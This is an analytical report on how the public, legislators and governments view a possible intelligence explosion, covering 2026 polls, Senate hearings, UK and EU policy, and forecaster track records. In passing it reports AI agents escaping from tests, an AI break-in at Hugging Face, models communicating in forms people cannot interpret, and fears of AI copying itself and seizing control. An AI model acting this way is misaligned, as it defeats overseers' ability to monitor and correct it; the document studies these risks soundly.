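The full results in Bryson Gillette's report suggest that about a third of adults thought expert-level AI was very likely to lead quickly to superhuman AI, although the report concludes that few people think so. This is the closest the polls come to measuring public views on feedback. Respondents rated the likelihood from 0 to 100, and the report splits the results by quiz score. One set of figures (67% for high scorers, 52% for the middle group and 30% for low scorers) averages 52%, which matches the half of adults who thought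 AI without safeguards was very likely to cause serious harm. The other set (42%, 31% and 20%) is therefore presumably about the jump to superhuman AI, and it averages 32%. The estimate of a third assumes that both sets use the same cut-off for "very likely".

Machine-learning researchers look more doubtful than the public. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 9% gave the argument for explosive progress more than an 80% chance of being broadly correct. The comparison is loose because the researchers' question covered all technology, but it doesn't suggest that the public rejects an idea most researchers accept.

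Before respondents answered, Bryson Gillette told them that many AI researchers believed the transition could take "months or even weeks", because AI systems could speed up their own improvement. That probably increased the number who expected a jump. It may also have led respondents to take "quickly" to mean within months or weeks. Someone who expects expert-level AI in 2027 and superhuman AI in 2030 might then answer that the jump won't be quick. Three years would still be fast by the standards of the AI Impacts respondents, who gave a similar jump within two years a median chance of only 10%.

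In 2024 people seem to have expected a longer wait. About half thought that AI at least ten times as intelligent as a human would exist by the 2040s, roughly a decade after they expected human-level AI. Only about 30% thought a superintelligence was likely to speed up economic growth radically, while 40% thought it was likely to try to destroy human civilisation. Many people apparently find it easier to imagine superintelligence as a hostile machine than as a large, fast research workforce.

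A few poll questions mention self-improving AI, but they measure opposition to it rather than how likely people think it is or how fast they think it would go. In the 2025 survey, 59% considered "systems improving without human permission" a good reason not to develop expert-level AI, and 64% had a similar view of superhuman AI improving beyond human intervention. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) reports a poll of 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February. It found that 76% agreed that nobody should design AI systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves without human help, refuse to be switched off or control weapons of mass destruction, while 18% weren't sure. A voter who didn't object to self-improvement but didn't want AI to control nuclear weapons could easily have agreed.

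### How worried people were in autumn 2026

The September polls followed alarming news. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes an Anthropic researcher who quit and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Dario Amodei had also just called on the leading US companies to cooperate on slowing AI development. Politico polled more than 2,000 adults that month, and *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports its main result. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) followed on 30 September. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll taken before that news.

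| Source | Sample and date | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Common Dreams, on Politico's poll | Over 2,000 US adults, September 2026 | At least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Jain | 3,008 registered voters, 29 May to 3 June 2026 | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
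| Dupont and colleagues | US adults, published May 2024 | More than a 10% chance that superintelligence causes human extinction within 100 years | 22% |

Differences in wording could explain much of the range from 73% to 27%. Someone who gives AI a 15% chance of ending humanity can truthfully say that they are concerned and that the risk is moderate, but not that extinction is likely. The 22% is harder to reconcile with the 63%. Either many people use "moderate" for a chance below 10%, or opinion shifted a lot in two years. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'lilerin çoğunluğu yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, 17% of Politico respondents called the destruction of humanity almost certain and 20% called the risk seriously high.

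In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, interviewed between 24 and 28 September, 64% thought AI in the US was developing too quickly and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. "Too quickly" is a judgement about what pace is acceptable, so a person worried about jobs could give that answer while believing that AI progress had slowed.

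CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents. Harmful uses of AI don't require an intelligence explosion, and many are possible with today's models.

*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports another poll from late September, which was more specific about the technology. Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. If companies built it, 61% thought that humans would keep little or no control over it, and 58% opposed building it. The answers about control are predictions, but they are conditional on superintelligence existing, so they don't show how likely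 it is or how soon it might arrive.

Worry about AI depends on more than what people learn about its abilities. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share among conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same AI progress, so either they heard different things about it or political loyalties affected how they reacted.

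All these figures are for Americans, including those from Public First, which also polled British adults in 2024. People elsewhere may have quite different views, especially in countries with no leading AI company.

### Beliefs or answers made up on the spot

People usually answer a pollster's question even if they have never thought about it. Survey researchers call an opinion made up on the spot a non-attitude. On a 0-to-100 scale, someone with no idea may say 50 just to express uncertainty. If half of a sample does this, a quarter says 20% and a quarter says 80%, the median is 50%, although nobody has a reason to think the odds are even. Such answers could partly explain the 54% median from 2018. They can't fully explain it, because a quarter of those respondents gave 30% or less and another quarter gave 70% or more.

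The 2025 survey shows signs of the same problem. Very few respondents chose "never" when asked when expert-level or superhuman AI would arrive. Yet on a separate question about how development would go, 15% thought expert-level AI would be prevented and 23% thought superhuman AI would be. Some may have meant a temporary block. It is also quite possible that they had no settled view and thought of different things when answering each question.

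People can also agree with both positive and negative statements about AI. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones, so at least 21% agreed with both. Those answers are consistent, since AI could do both, but a poll that asked only one of the questions would give a one-sided picture.

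The Annenberg survey offers a more direct test, because 1,241 of its respondents had answered the same questions about four months earlier. The correlation between a person's two answers would be 1 if everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and about 0 if people answered at random. It was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country, 0.55 for views on new data centres nearby, and only 0.56 even for how much people had heard about AI. This suggests that people have real opinions but hold them loosely. Some people also changed their minds, as opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points. Nobody seems to have run this test on expected dates or on a jump to superhuman AI. Those questions are further from daily life than a nearby data centre, so the answers are probably less stable.

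People express general worry about AI even when pollsters don't suggest it. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults answered open-ended questions aloud between 23 March and 3 April, and concern was widespread. Policy preferences also stay the same when the question changes. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gave 1,007 likely voters a series of choices on 10 and 11 June, and they preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative.

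The public's worry is mostly real, but the early dates people give reflect a vague expectation. Their views on a rapid jump are the least reliable, because Bryson Gillette described the idea to them shortly before asking about it. A pollster could measure the description's effect by giving it to only half the sample. If 30% of the other half also thought a rapid jump very likely, the description would not have caused the belief.

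### What is left of the gap with insiders

People at AI companies differ from the public more clearly in how their beliefs fit together than in how worried they are or how soon they expect human-level AI. Kokotajlo expects companies to automate AI research soon, and he expects this to speed up progress and lead to superintelligence. A new measurement of the pace at Anthropic can therefore shift all his dates. Someone who told Bryson Gillette that expert-level AI would arrive within two years probably hasn't reasoned through steps like these, and METR's estimate would give them no obvious reason to change their answer.

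Better information might close some of the gap. If the reading of Bryson Gillette's figures above is right, 42% of high scorers on the quiz thought a rapid jump very likely, against 20% of low scorers. But high scorers also tended to be older, richer and more educated, so teaching low scorers the same facts might not change their minds as much as that difference suggests. More than half of the high scorers still didn't think a jump very likely, and Erdil, who knows far more about AI than almost any of them, also doubts it.

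The widest gap is in how much the subject matters to people. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought AI was likely to cause extinction left it off that list, and they made up a quarter of all voters. In a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,001 registered voters between 20 and 23 March, 66% were extremely or very concerned about AI, compared with 86% for inflation and 80% for gas prices. Few people who expected an intelligence explosion within a few years, with extinction as a likely result, would be more concerned about gas prices. Most of the voters who called extinction likely probably imagine it as far off, don't hold the belief firmly, or think nothing they vote for would make a difference.

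## What legislators and governments know

Nobody seems to have published a survey asking legislators how likely an intelligence explosion is. Evidence of their beliefs comes from hearings, bills, letters and remarks to reporters, and it's easy to read too much into it. A politician may know the phrase "recursive self-improvement" without thinking it will happen, or may expect it but have no plan for it.

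### The Senate hearing in September

Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI planned to reach superintelligence by automating AI research (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He said they could succeed "any year now" and put the chance at about 50% by the end of 2028. He compared people at these companies today to managers with AI employees. After automation, he said, they would be more like the board of a company staffed entirely by AI, and would depend on AI's own explanations of what was going on.

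The 50% is the probability of automation, not of an intelligence explosion. By late November, Kokotajlo already thought full automation was slightly more likely than not in 2027, a year earlier than he had told the senators.

The Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs' *Rogue AI* (2026) lists the hearing's subject as attacks by AI agents, and OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face dominated the discussion. The senators' replies that Liu (2026) describes in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* mostly concern that incident or China rather than an intelligence explosion. Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman, wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat, worried that companies never report many incidents. Gary Peters and Joni Ernst, from opposite parties, both feared that China would carry on if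 the US slowed down. Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

None of these replies shows what the senator thinks of the 50% estimate. Hawley's rule would give a company a reason to keep its agents out of other people's computers, but a company that is only speeding up its own research hasn't damaged anything yet. Someone could make the argument about China whether they thought an explosion was 5% or 95% likely.

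The senators did hear some of the best public evidence. Another witness was Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies deception by AI models. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of the company's research. Liu reports that Hobbhahn also told the senators that fully automated AI researchers could arrive within two years. When Gallego asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form that people couldn't clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered "minus 12 months," meaning that this had begun a year earlier.

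### The rest of Congress

Parts of the idea had reached Congress well before this. In March 2025, the RAND Corporation's Jim Mitre warned the Senate Armed Services Committee that very capable AI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025). *Congress Asks Better Questions* (Mowshowitz) describes a House hearing that June at which the Republican Nathaniel Moran asked about strategic surprise from automated AI research, which is very close to the question of an intelligence explosion. The Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip there from *The Matrix* about a rogue AI army. The record of another hearing, *Shaping Tomorrow* (U.S. House of Representatives), includes an article Representative Burlison submitted about a Google AI system that designs algorithms.

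*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House roundtable in April where members raised concerns about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, AI-made pornography of real people, and military AI that might refuse on moral grounds to take lethal action.

Congressional interest rose sharply in September, after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of Congress's 535 voting members, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a month earlier, 51 House Democrats, 12% of the House, had signed letters to the two companies about agents that had escaped from tests. These counts are a poor guide to how many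 members believe in an intelligence explosion, because a member can be alarmed by hacking alone, and a member who thinks an explosion is likely may see no benefit in saying so.

Solender also quotes an anonymous senior Democrat on a House committee, who said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their credibility. The member still supported a special committee on AI, partly because it would be "a waste" to have their own staff learn the subject in depth. This is only one person, but it suggests how a legislator can reject a forecast without examining the evidence for it. Coxon's warning was also about extinction, and someone who rejects that could still expect AI research to speed up enormously.

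Understanding the idea doesn't determine which policies a member supports. Moran understands it, but when others were demanding immediate action in September, he wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for deliberate, prudent policymaking.

Few bills address the acceleration of AI research. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes two bills from July, one to let federal authorities halt AI models and one to require independent security audits. Semafor reports that three senators, including Majority Leader John Thune, were working on a bipartisan safety bill. One of them, Ted Cruz, described its subject as catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". The closest is Bernie Sanders's bill, which would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according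 to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Sanders had said beforehand that it would also pause advanced AI, which could prevent an intelligence explosion.

Common Dreams quotes Paul Williams, who runs a public policy centre, as saying that the Senate committee responsible for technology had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months. Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing instead. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* lists Hinton and Cotra among the speakers, so senators who attended could question someone who has estimated how much AI speeds up research.

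The White House is familiar with the term "super intelligence", which is in the name of the US government's AI testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), the center gets about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

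### Britain, the European Union and China

The British government has gone furthest in acknowledging that an intelligence explosion is possible. On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026), the government body that tests advanced AI, sent a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had it published the next day. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) quotes its main points. The institute's leaders believe, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. They also warn that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might come only "once it is already under way".

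Burnham repeated much of this to a parliamentary committee and said that recursive self-improvement had come a lot closer in recent months, but gave no probability. In September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), had told a committee chair only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". METR's report on Anthropic came out between the two statements.

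The plans are less developed. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announces a cabinet committee on AI, new standards for discussion and an attempt to get the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact". It also cites £500 million in the Budget, but that covers cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils as well as testing frontier AI. The announcement doesn't set out what Britain would do if a company reported that its research was suddenly running ten times faster. ABC News reports that Burnham wants the compact signed at a summit in November 2027. If Lifland and colleagues are right about a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, AI could take over AI research before the compact is signed.

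In September, some other leaders called in more general terms for pacing and coordination. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed their calls but wanted practical steps. A group of heads of state also issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Brakel (2026), responding for the Future of Life Institute in *We must pressure AI companies*, called for an immediate limit on recursive self-improvement.

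The European Union's voluntary 2025 code of practice for makers of general-purpose AI includes loss of human control among the risks signatories must assess. An intelligence explosion could lead to loss of control, but so could other things, and the code is not a forecast of either.

There is less evidence about China. A safety framework from a Chinese standards committee in 2024 warned that AI might one day copy itself, acquire resources and try to take control from people. This suggests that at least some Chinese officials take loss of control seriously, but not whether the leadership expects automated research to speed up progress. In Washington, China comes up mostly as a rival. For example, Toner (2026), *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, was given at a hearing on Chinese theft of American innovation. The two governments have a dialogue on AI, and Stan (2026),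 *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, reports that the US Treasury Secretary planned to propose a system for warning each other of AI incidents. If a company's research sped up without any accident, such a system might not trigger a warning.

### What governments can see

To judge how close an intelligence explosion is, a government would want to know how much of a company's research is led by AI, how fast its models are improving, and how it divides its chips between research and customers. Testing models doesn't reveal any of this. In a written answer published as UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a Foreign Office minister said on 3 December that the AI Security Institute tests the most capable models before deployment. By the time of those tests, a company may have been using the model in its own research for months.

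In its letter, the institute relies largely on numbers the companies chose to release, though it may have seen more in confidence. The letter's figures on automated research, as summarised in ai-monitor's German blog *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), come from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. OpenAI reports that each researcher now directs nearly six working days of agent work per day, up from half a day at the start of the year.

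Very few laws require AI companies to release such numbers. In a September letter to the US Senate, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies complained that company transparency was voluntary and that lawmakers had no "meaningful insight" into what the models can do (ARI, 2026). The second complaint is an exaggeration, given what Anthropic and OpenAI publish, but the groups are right that the companies decide what to include.

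California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, comes closest to requiring companies to report on how they use AI internally. As passed, it requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A company could comply without disclosing how fast its research is moving or how much of it AI leads. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents, but it largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and an intelligence explosion could begin inside a company with a model it hasn't released.

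*AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of the House of Commons science committee, asked Britain's AI minister in September what reporting requirements existed for incidents like the Hugging Face break-in and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The government's cyber security bill would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but those reports also wouldn't cover the pace of research.

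Older investor protection laws have been more useful. Companies that sell shares to the public in the US have to disclose important risks to investors, and Anthropic said in an amended stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had to make that filing because it was going public, and a company that stays private doesn't have to make one.

### Whether officials should discount what companies predict

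Officials have good reasons to be wary of AI companies' claims. A company that is raising money benefits if investors think it is about to automate research, and strict rules could hurt its smaller rivals more than they hurt the company itself. Company leaders have called for slower development, but Kokotajlo told the Senate that the companies hadn't meaningfully slowed down. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks their competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Gioino (2026), in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google couldn't tell New York City Council how big the risk was.

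A forecast from an interested party can deserve little weight even if the party is sincere. As an invented example, suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance of an intelligence explosion within a few years. Suppose also that an AI company would predict one 90% of the time if it was coming and 60% of the time if it wasn't, because the prediction is good for business. Hearing the company's prediction should then raise the official's estimate only to about 14%.

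By the same reasoning, evidence deserves more weight if it was costly to produce or if someone else has checked it. If a finding like METR's is four times as likely in a world heading for an explosion as in one that isn't, the official should go from 10% to about 31%. Coxon gave up his equity to speak out, although he had been at Anthropic for only four months. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, notes that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to build the capacity to pace automated research. Most of them would presumably lose money if the government did so.

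Companies can also have reasons to play down an acceleration, since admitting one invites regulation. Anthropic's public risk report put its speed-up at "less than a factor of 2" when its private estimate was just under 2. An official who assumes that companies always exaggerate would have lowered that figure, moving it further from the private estimate.

Discounting therefore works much better on predictions than on measurements. But officials can't check the measurements either, and if the AI Security Institute is right about when clear evidence will appear, officials who waited for it would find out late.

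### The call for a subpoena

The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz agrees, and wants Congress to see METR's unredacted report and learn what else Anthropic and Dario Amodei know and "really think" about the acceleration.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the redacted material from METR's report on the company. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied on 4 December that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not share the material, which it called commercially sensitive. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". In a letter with the same title, Byrne (2026) answered that day that withholding something from publication does not justify refusing to share it with a committee in confidence,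 and asked for a copy by 11 December.

Members of Congress have also been refused some information. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), Rep. Greg Casar complains that both companies answered the August letters only in part.

The unredacted report could settle how much of the rise in Anthropic's pace is due to AI. Outsiders have to take METR's word for its guess of 80%, but a committee with technical staff could examine the reasoning behind it. The committee could also see what METR found about bottlenecks, which bears on how much faster research could get, though it would still not learn what happens after full automation.

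A subpoena also has drawbacks. Anthropic let METR in voluntarily, and if Congress then subpoenaed the results, other companies might refuse such studies or stop writing things down. There is also a real risk that the documents would leak, which could help competitors. Congress would learn nothing from them about OpenAI or Google. Asking every leading company for the same few figures would be fairer and more informative. The evidence would also need regular updating, since METR's visit ended in October.

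## How far to trust each group of forecasters

Until companies publish such figures regularly, outsiders have to decide whose forecasts to believe. Nobody has a track record of predicting intelligence explosions, but many people have one for AI progress.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. The forecasts came from an article he wrote in March 2025, the LEAP panel, in which he took part, the "AI 2027" scenario and company leaders' statements. AI experts had expected too little progress, though they did better than superforecasters and the public. Company leaders had mostly been slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks it would have worked well to assume that anything they predicted in six months would take six to 18.

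| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd, more bullish than most: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, well above average: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: three hours by the end of 2026 | Three hours by April 2026 |
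| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize | Over 1,000 AI researchers, in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Several of these misses probably share a cause. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd often forecast a result halfway between the old trend and the faster one, but the faster one continued. The table therefore contains fewer than six separate mistakes. Forecasters did better on the economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

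Todd's claim that "almost everyone" underestimated progress depends on whose forecasts he counted. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a different survey, in which the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 points too low on a hacking test and roughly right on most other tests.

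How accurate company leaders seem depends on how their forecasts are scored. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts a forecast as a miss if it hasn't come true by its deadline. By August, four of the five forecasts it had settled were misses, including Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. A prediction that comes true a year late fails this test but could still fit Todd's correction. A leader whose predictions are reliably a year too early is still useful to someone asking about the next three years. The site also logs the "loudest" predictions, which are probably more extreme than most.

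### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI progress that later occurred.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
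|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better in every row. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But language models improved faster than people expected, which affected all four. If the four outcomes count as a single surprise, the ratio is between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

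Across subjects, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. The experts' better results on AI may therefore be partly because experts tend to expect fast progress in their own field.

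Individual forecasters from both groups failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". Those rules do well because most things change slowly, but they would also predict no intelligence explosion every year until one happened.

Participants' short-run accuracy in the tournament had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so listening only to the most accurate forecasters would not have settled the disagreement about what AI will eventually do.

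### Older predictions

I. J. Good repeatedly tried to date the intelligence explosion or the machine that would cause it. According to Muehlhauser (2016), Good thought in 1959 that a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, in 1962 he gave 1978, and in 1970 he gave about 1994, plus or minus ten years. Each estimate was 16 to 24 years ahead of the year he made it.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala 2012) examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that over a third put it 16 to 25 years ahead. It also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. That would be a strong reason not to defer to experts, but *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) traced the result to a misread spreadsheet. The analysis had identified experts using a column that actually recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority,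 so Good and several others appeared as both experts and non-experts.

The popular history of failed AI predictions is also somewhat unfair. Early researchers did make some very bad forecasts, but people remember the worst ones and forget that other researchers disagreed. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting human-level AI in three to eight years, though he vehemently denied saying it. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42% expected human-level AI to take more than 50 years. Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that this group doesn't seem especially optimistic.

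### Why a good record may not carry over

Forecasters who correctly predicted benchmark scores were right that AI would keep improving quickly. That is a reason to trust them on automation, although benchmarks leave out much of what researchers do. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, and it pays for more chips. But neither benchmark scores nor revenue measures whether automated research would keep speeding itself up. Two people could have made identical FrontierMath forecasts while one thought the returns to research effort were 0.5 and the other 1.5.

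Trusting forecasters because they were right about benchmarks can also mean adopting their untested beliefs. Suppose 40 out of 100 forecasters expected fast progress on benchmarks, and 30 of those 40 also expected an intelligence explosion. Of the other 60, only 10 expected one. If progress is fast and everyone listens only to the 40 who predicted it, the share expecting an explosion rises from 40% to 75%, although nothing has tested the explosion forecast. The rise is justified only if whatever made those 40 right about benchmarks also makes them better at judging the feedback that would drive an explosion.

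METR's measurement of a faster pace at Anthropic is closer to a test of feedback. Even Kokotajlo's model had assigned a very low probability to a speed-up that large.

### The case for deferring to insiders

The argument for adopting the insiders' estimates has three premises: insiders know things that outsiders don't, this knowledge makes their forecasts more accurate, and they say what they believe.

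METR's visit to Anthropic was an unusually good test of what insiders know. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration before it saw the private data. Six weeks before METR published, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. People inside the labs had also been saying openly that progress was very fast, and Mowshowitz asks why outsiders expected the private data to show anything different.

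This is a good reason to believe insiders about the present, but even they know less about the future. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Outsiders who suspect that the companies have private proof of a coming explosion are probably wrong.

Armstrong and Sotala summarise research finding that experts judge well when they repeat a task, get quick feedback and can break the problem into parts. A researcher who uses AI for work every day gets constant feedback about which tasks it can do, but nobody gets feedback about what happens after full automation.

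Knowledgeable people have been wrong together about AI before. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI researchers were far too optimistic. He was an outsider, and they had good reasons to dismiss him, but he turned out to be partly right. *AI prediction case study 2* concludes that the researchers should have been less certain, not that they should have believed every outside critic, since most such critics are wrong. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes a smaller, more recent case, in which people hoped that AI trained to reason about mathematics and code would also become good at tasks like booking a flight. During 2025 it became clear that the skills weren't carrying over that well.

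It is harder to test whether insiders are sincere, because companies can gain from exaggerating an acceleration and also from playing it down. Companies can be sued for misleading investors, so what Anthropic said about its acceleration threshold in a stock market filing deserves more weight than the same words in an interview.

Guessing at forecasters' motives is a poor way to decide how far to adjust their forecasts, because it's easy to invent a motive for anyone. Staff at AI companies have ideological motives as well as financial ones. Someone who joined to make AI safe has a reason to think dangerous AI is close, because otherwise their job matters less. A colleague who enjoys building powerful models has a reason to think the dangers are manageable. Outside the companies, a professor who has spent 20 years on a rival approach has a reason to expect current methods to stall.

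### Who goes to work at an AI company

A group of sincere, well-informed people can still be unrepresentative of their field. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 AI researchers give an intelligence explosion a 50% chance and the other 800 give it a 10% chance, for an average of 18%. If half of the first group (100 people) and 5% of the second (40 people) go to work at frontier companies, the average estimate inside those companies is 39%. That is more than double the average for the whole field, even though none of these employees has learned anything from working there.

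The old predictions show signs of this selection. After Grace found the error, Armstrong divided the same data by occupation. Among researchers working specifically on general AI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts guessed that such selection could move a group's median date about two decades earlier, and that people's greater willingness to publish early dates could move it by less than another decade.

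It wouldn't make sense to apply that correction to a forecast for 2028 by adding 20 years. Todd's results also suggest that people selected for optimism have recently been more accurate than everyone else. Selection explains why insiders might have started with high estimates, but it doesn't show that those estimates are wrong. Asking new employees for their estimates before they start, and again a year later, would help separate what they learned on the job from what they already believed. People who leave in alarm, or refuse to join because they fear an explosion, would complicate the comparison.

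Matthews (2026) is more favourable to the community around AI, arguing that small, intellectually flexible groups can spot a transformative trend that academia, finance and government miss. That seems true of AI over the past decade. But it's easy to pick out such a group after it has been right, and many other small groups with radical predictions have been wrong.

Members of a small community also influence one another. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* argues that people often think a technical argument has persuaded them when they are really trusting the person who made it. The post recommends saying whose estimate you have borrowed. In a note to *Broad Timelines*, one forecaster says they usually give probabilities close to what they would believe without deferring to others. They do this to avoid "deference cascades", in which people adopt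 one another's numbers and then treat the agreement as confirmation.

Social pressure can also push forecasters towards late dates. Muehlhauser quotes the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who wrote in 1976 that the field was on the border of respectability and "therefore on the border of crackpottery". A researcher who expected human-level AI soon would have had good reason to keep quiet. By then few experts were discussing it as a medium-term possibility, though this was partly because they had learned from the field's earlier failures.

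### Superforecasters and academic experts

Superforecasters usually own no shares in AI companies and have no career that depends on AI arriving soon. They also have practice at giving probabilities, which most people do badly. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the right answers to questions about AI. On one question about programming contests, the ranges overlapped so little that at most half of them could be right, even though people were free to give a range as wide as 0 to 100. The same overconfidence appeared on every question.

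The tournament showed that superforecasters can be wrong about AI despite their practice at forecasting. They do revise their forecasts, and by spring 2026 they expected AGI slightly sooner than the LEAP experts did, but they tend to revise them after the progress has happened. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, someone whose picture of AI is six months old is thinking of systems with less than a third of the current horizon. That delay matters a lot for a forecast about 2028 but hardly at all for one about 2060.

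Superforecasters may deserve the most trust on whether something will interrupt an intelligence explosion, such as a war over Taiwan, a treaty between the US and China or a new law. They built their reputation on forecasting events of this kind, there are many past cases to learn from, and AI researchers have no obvious advantage in predicting them.

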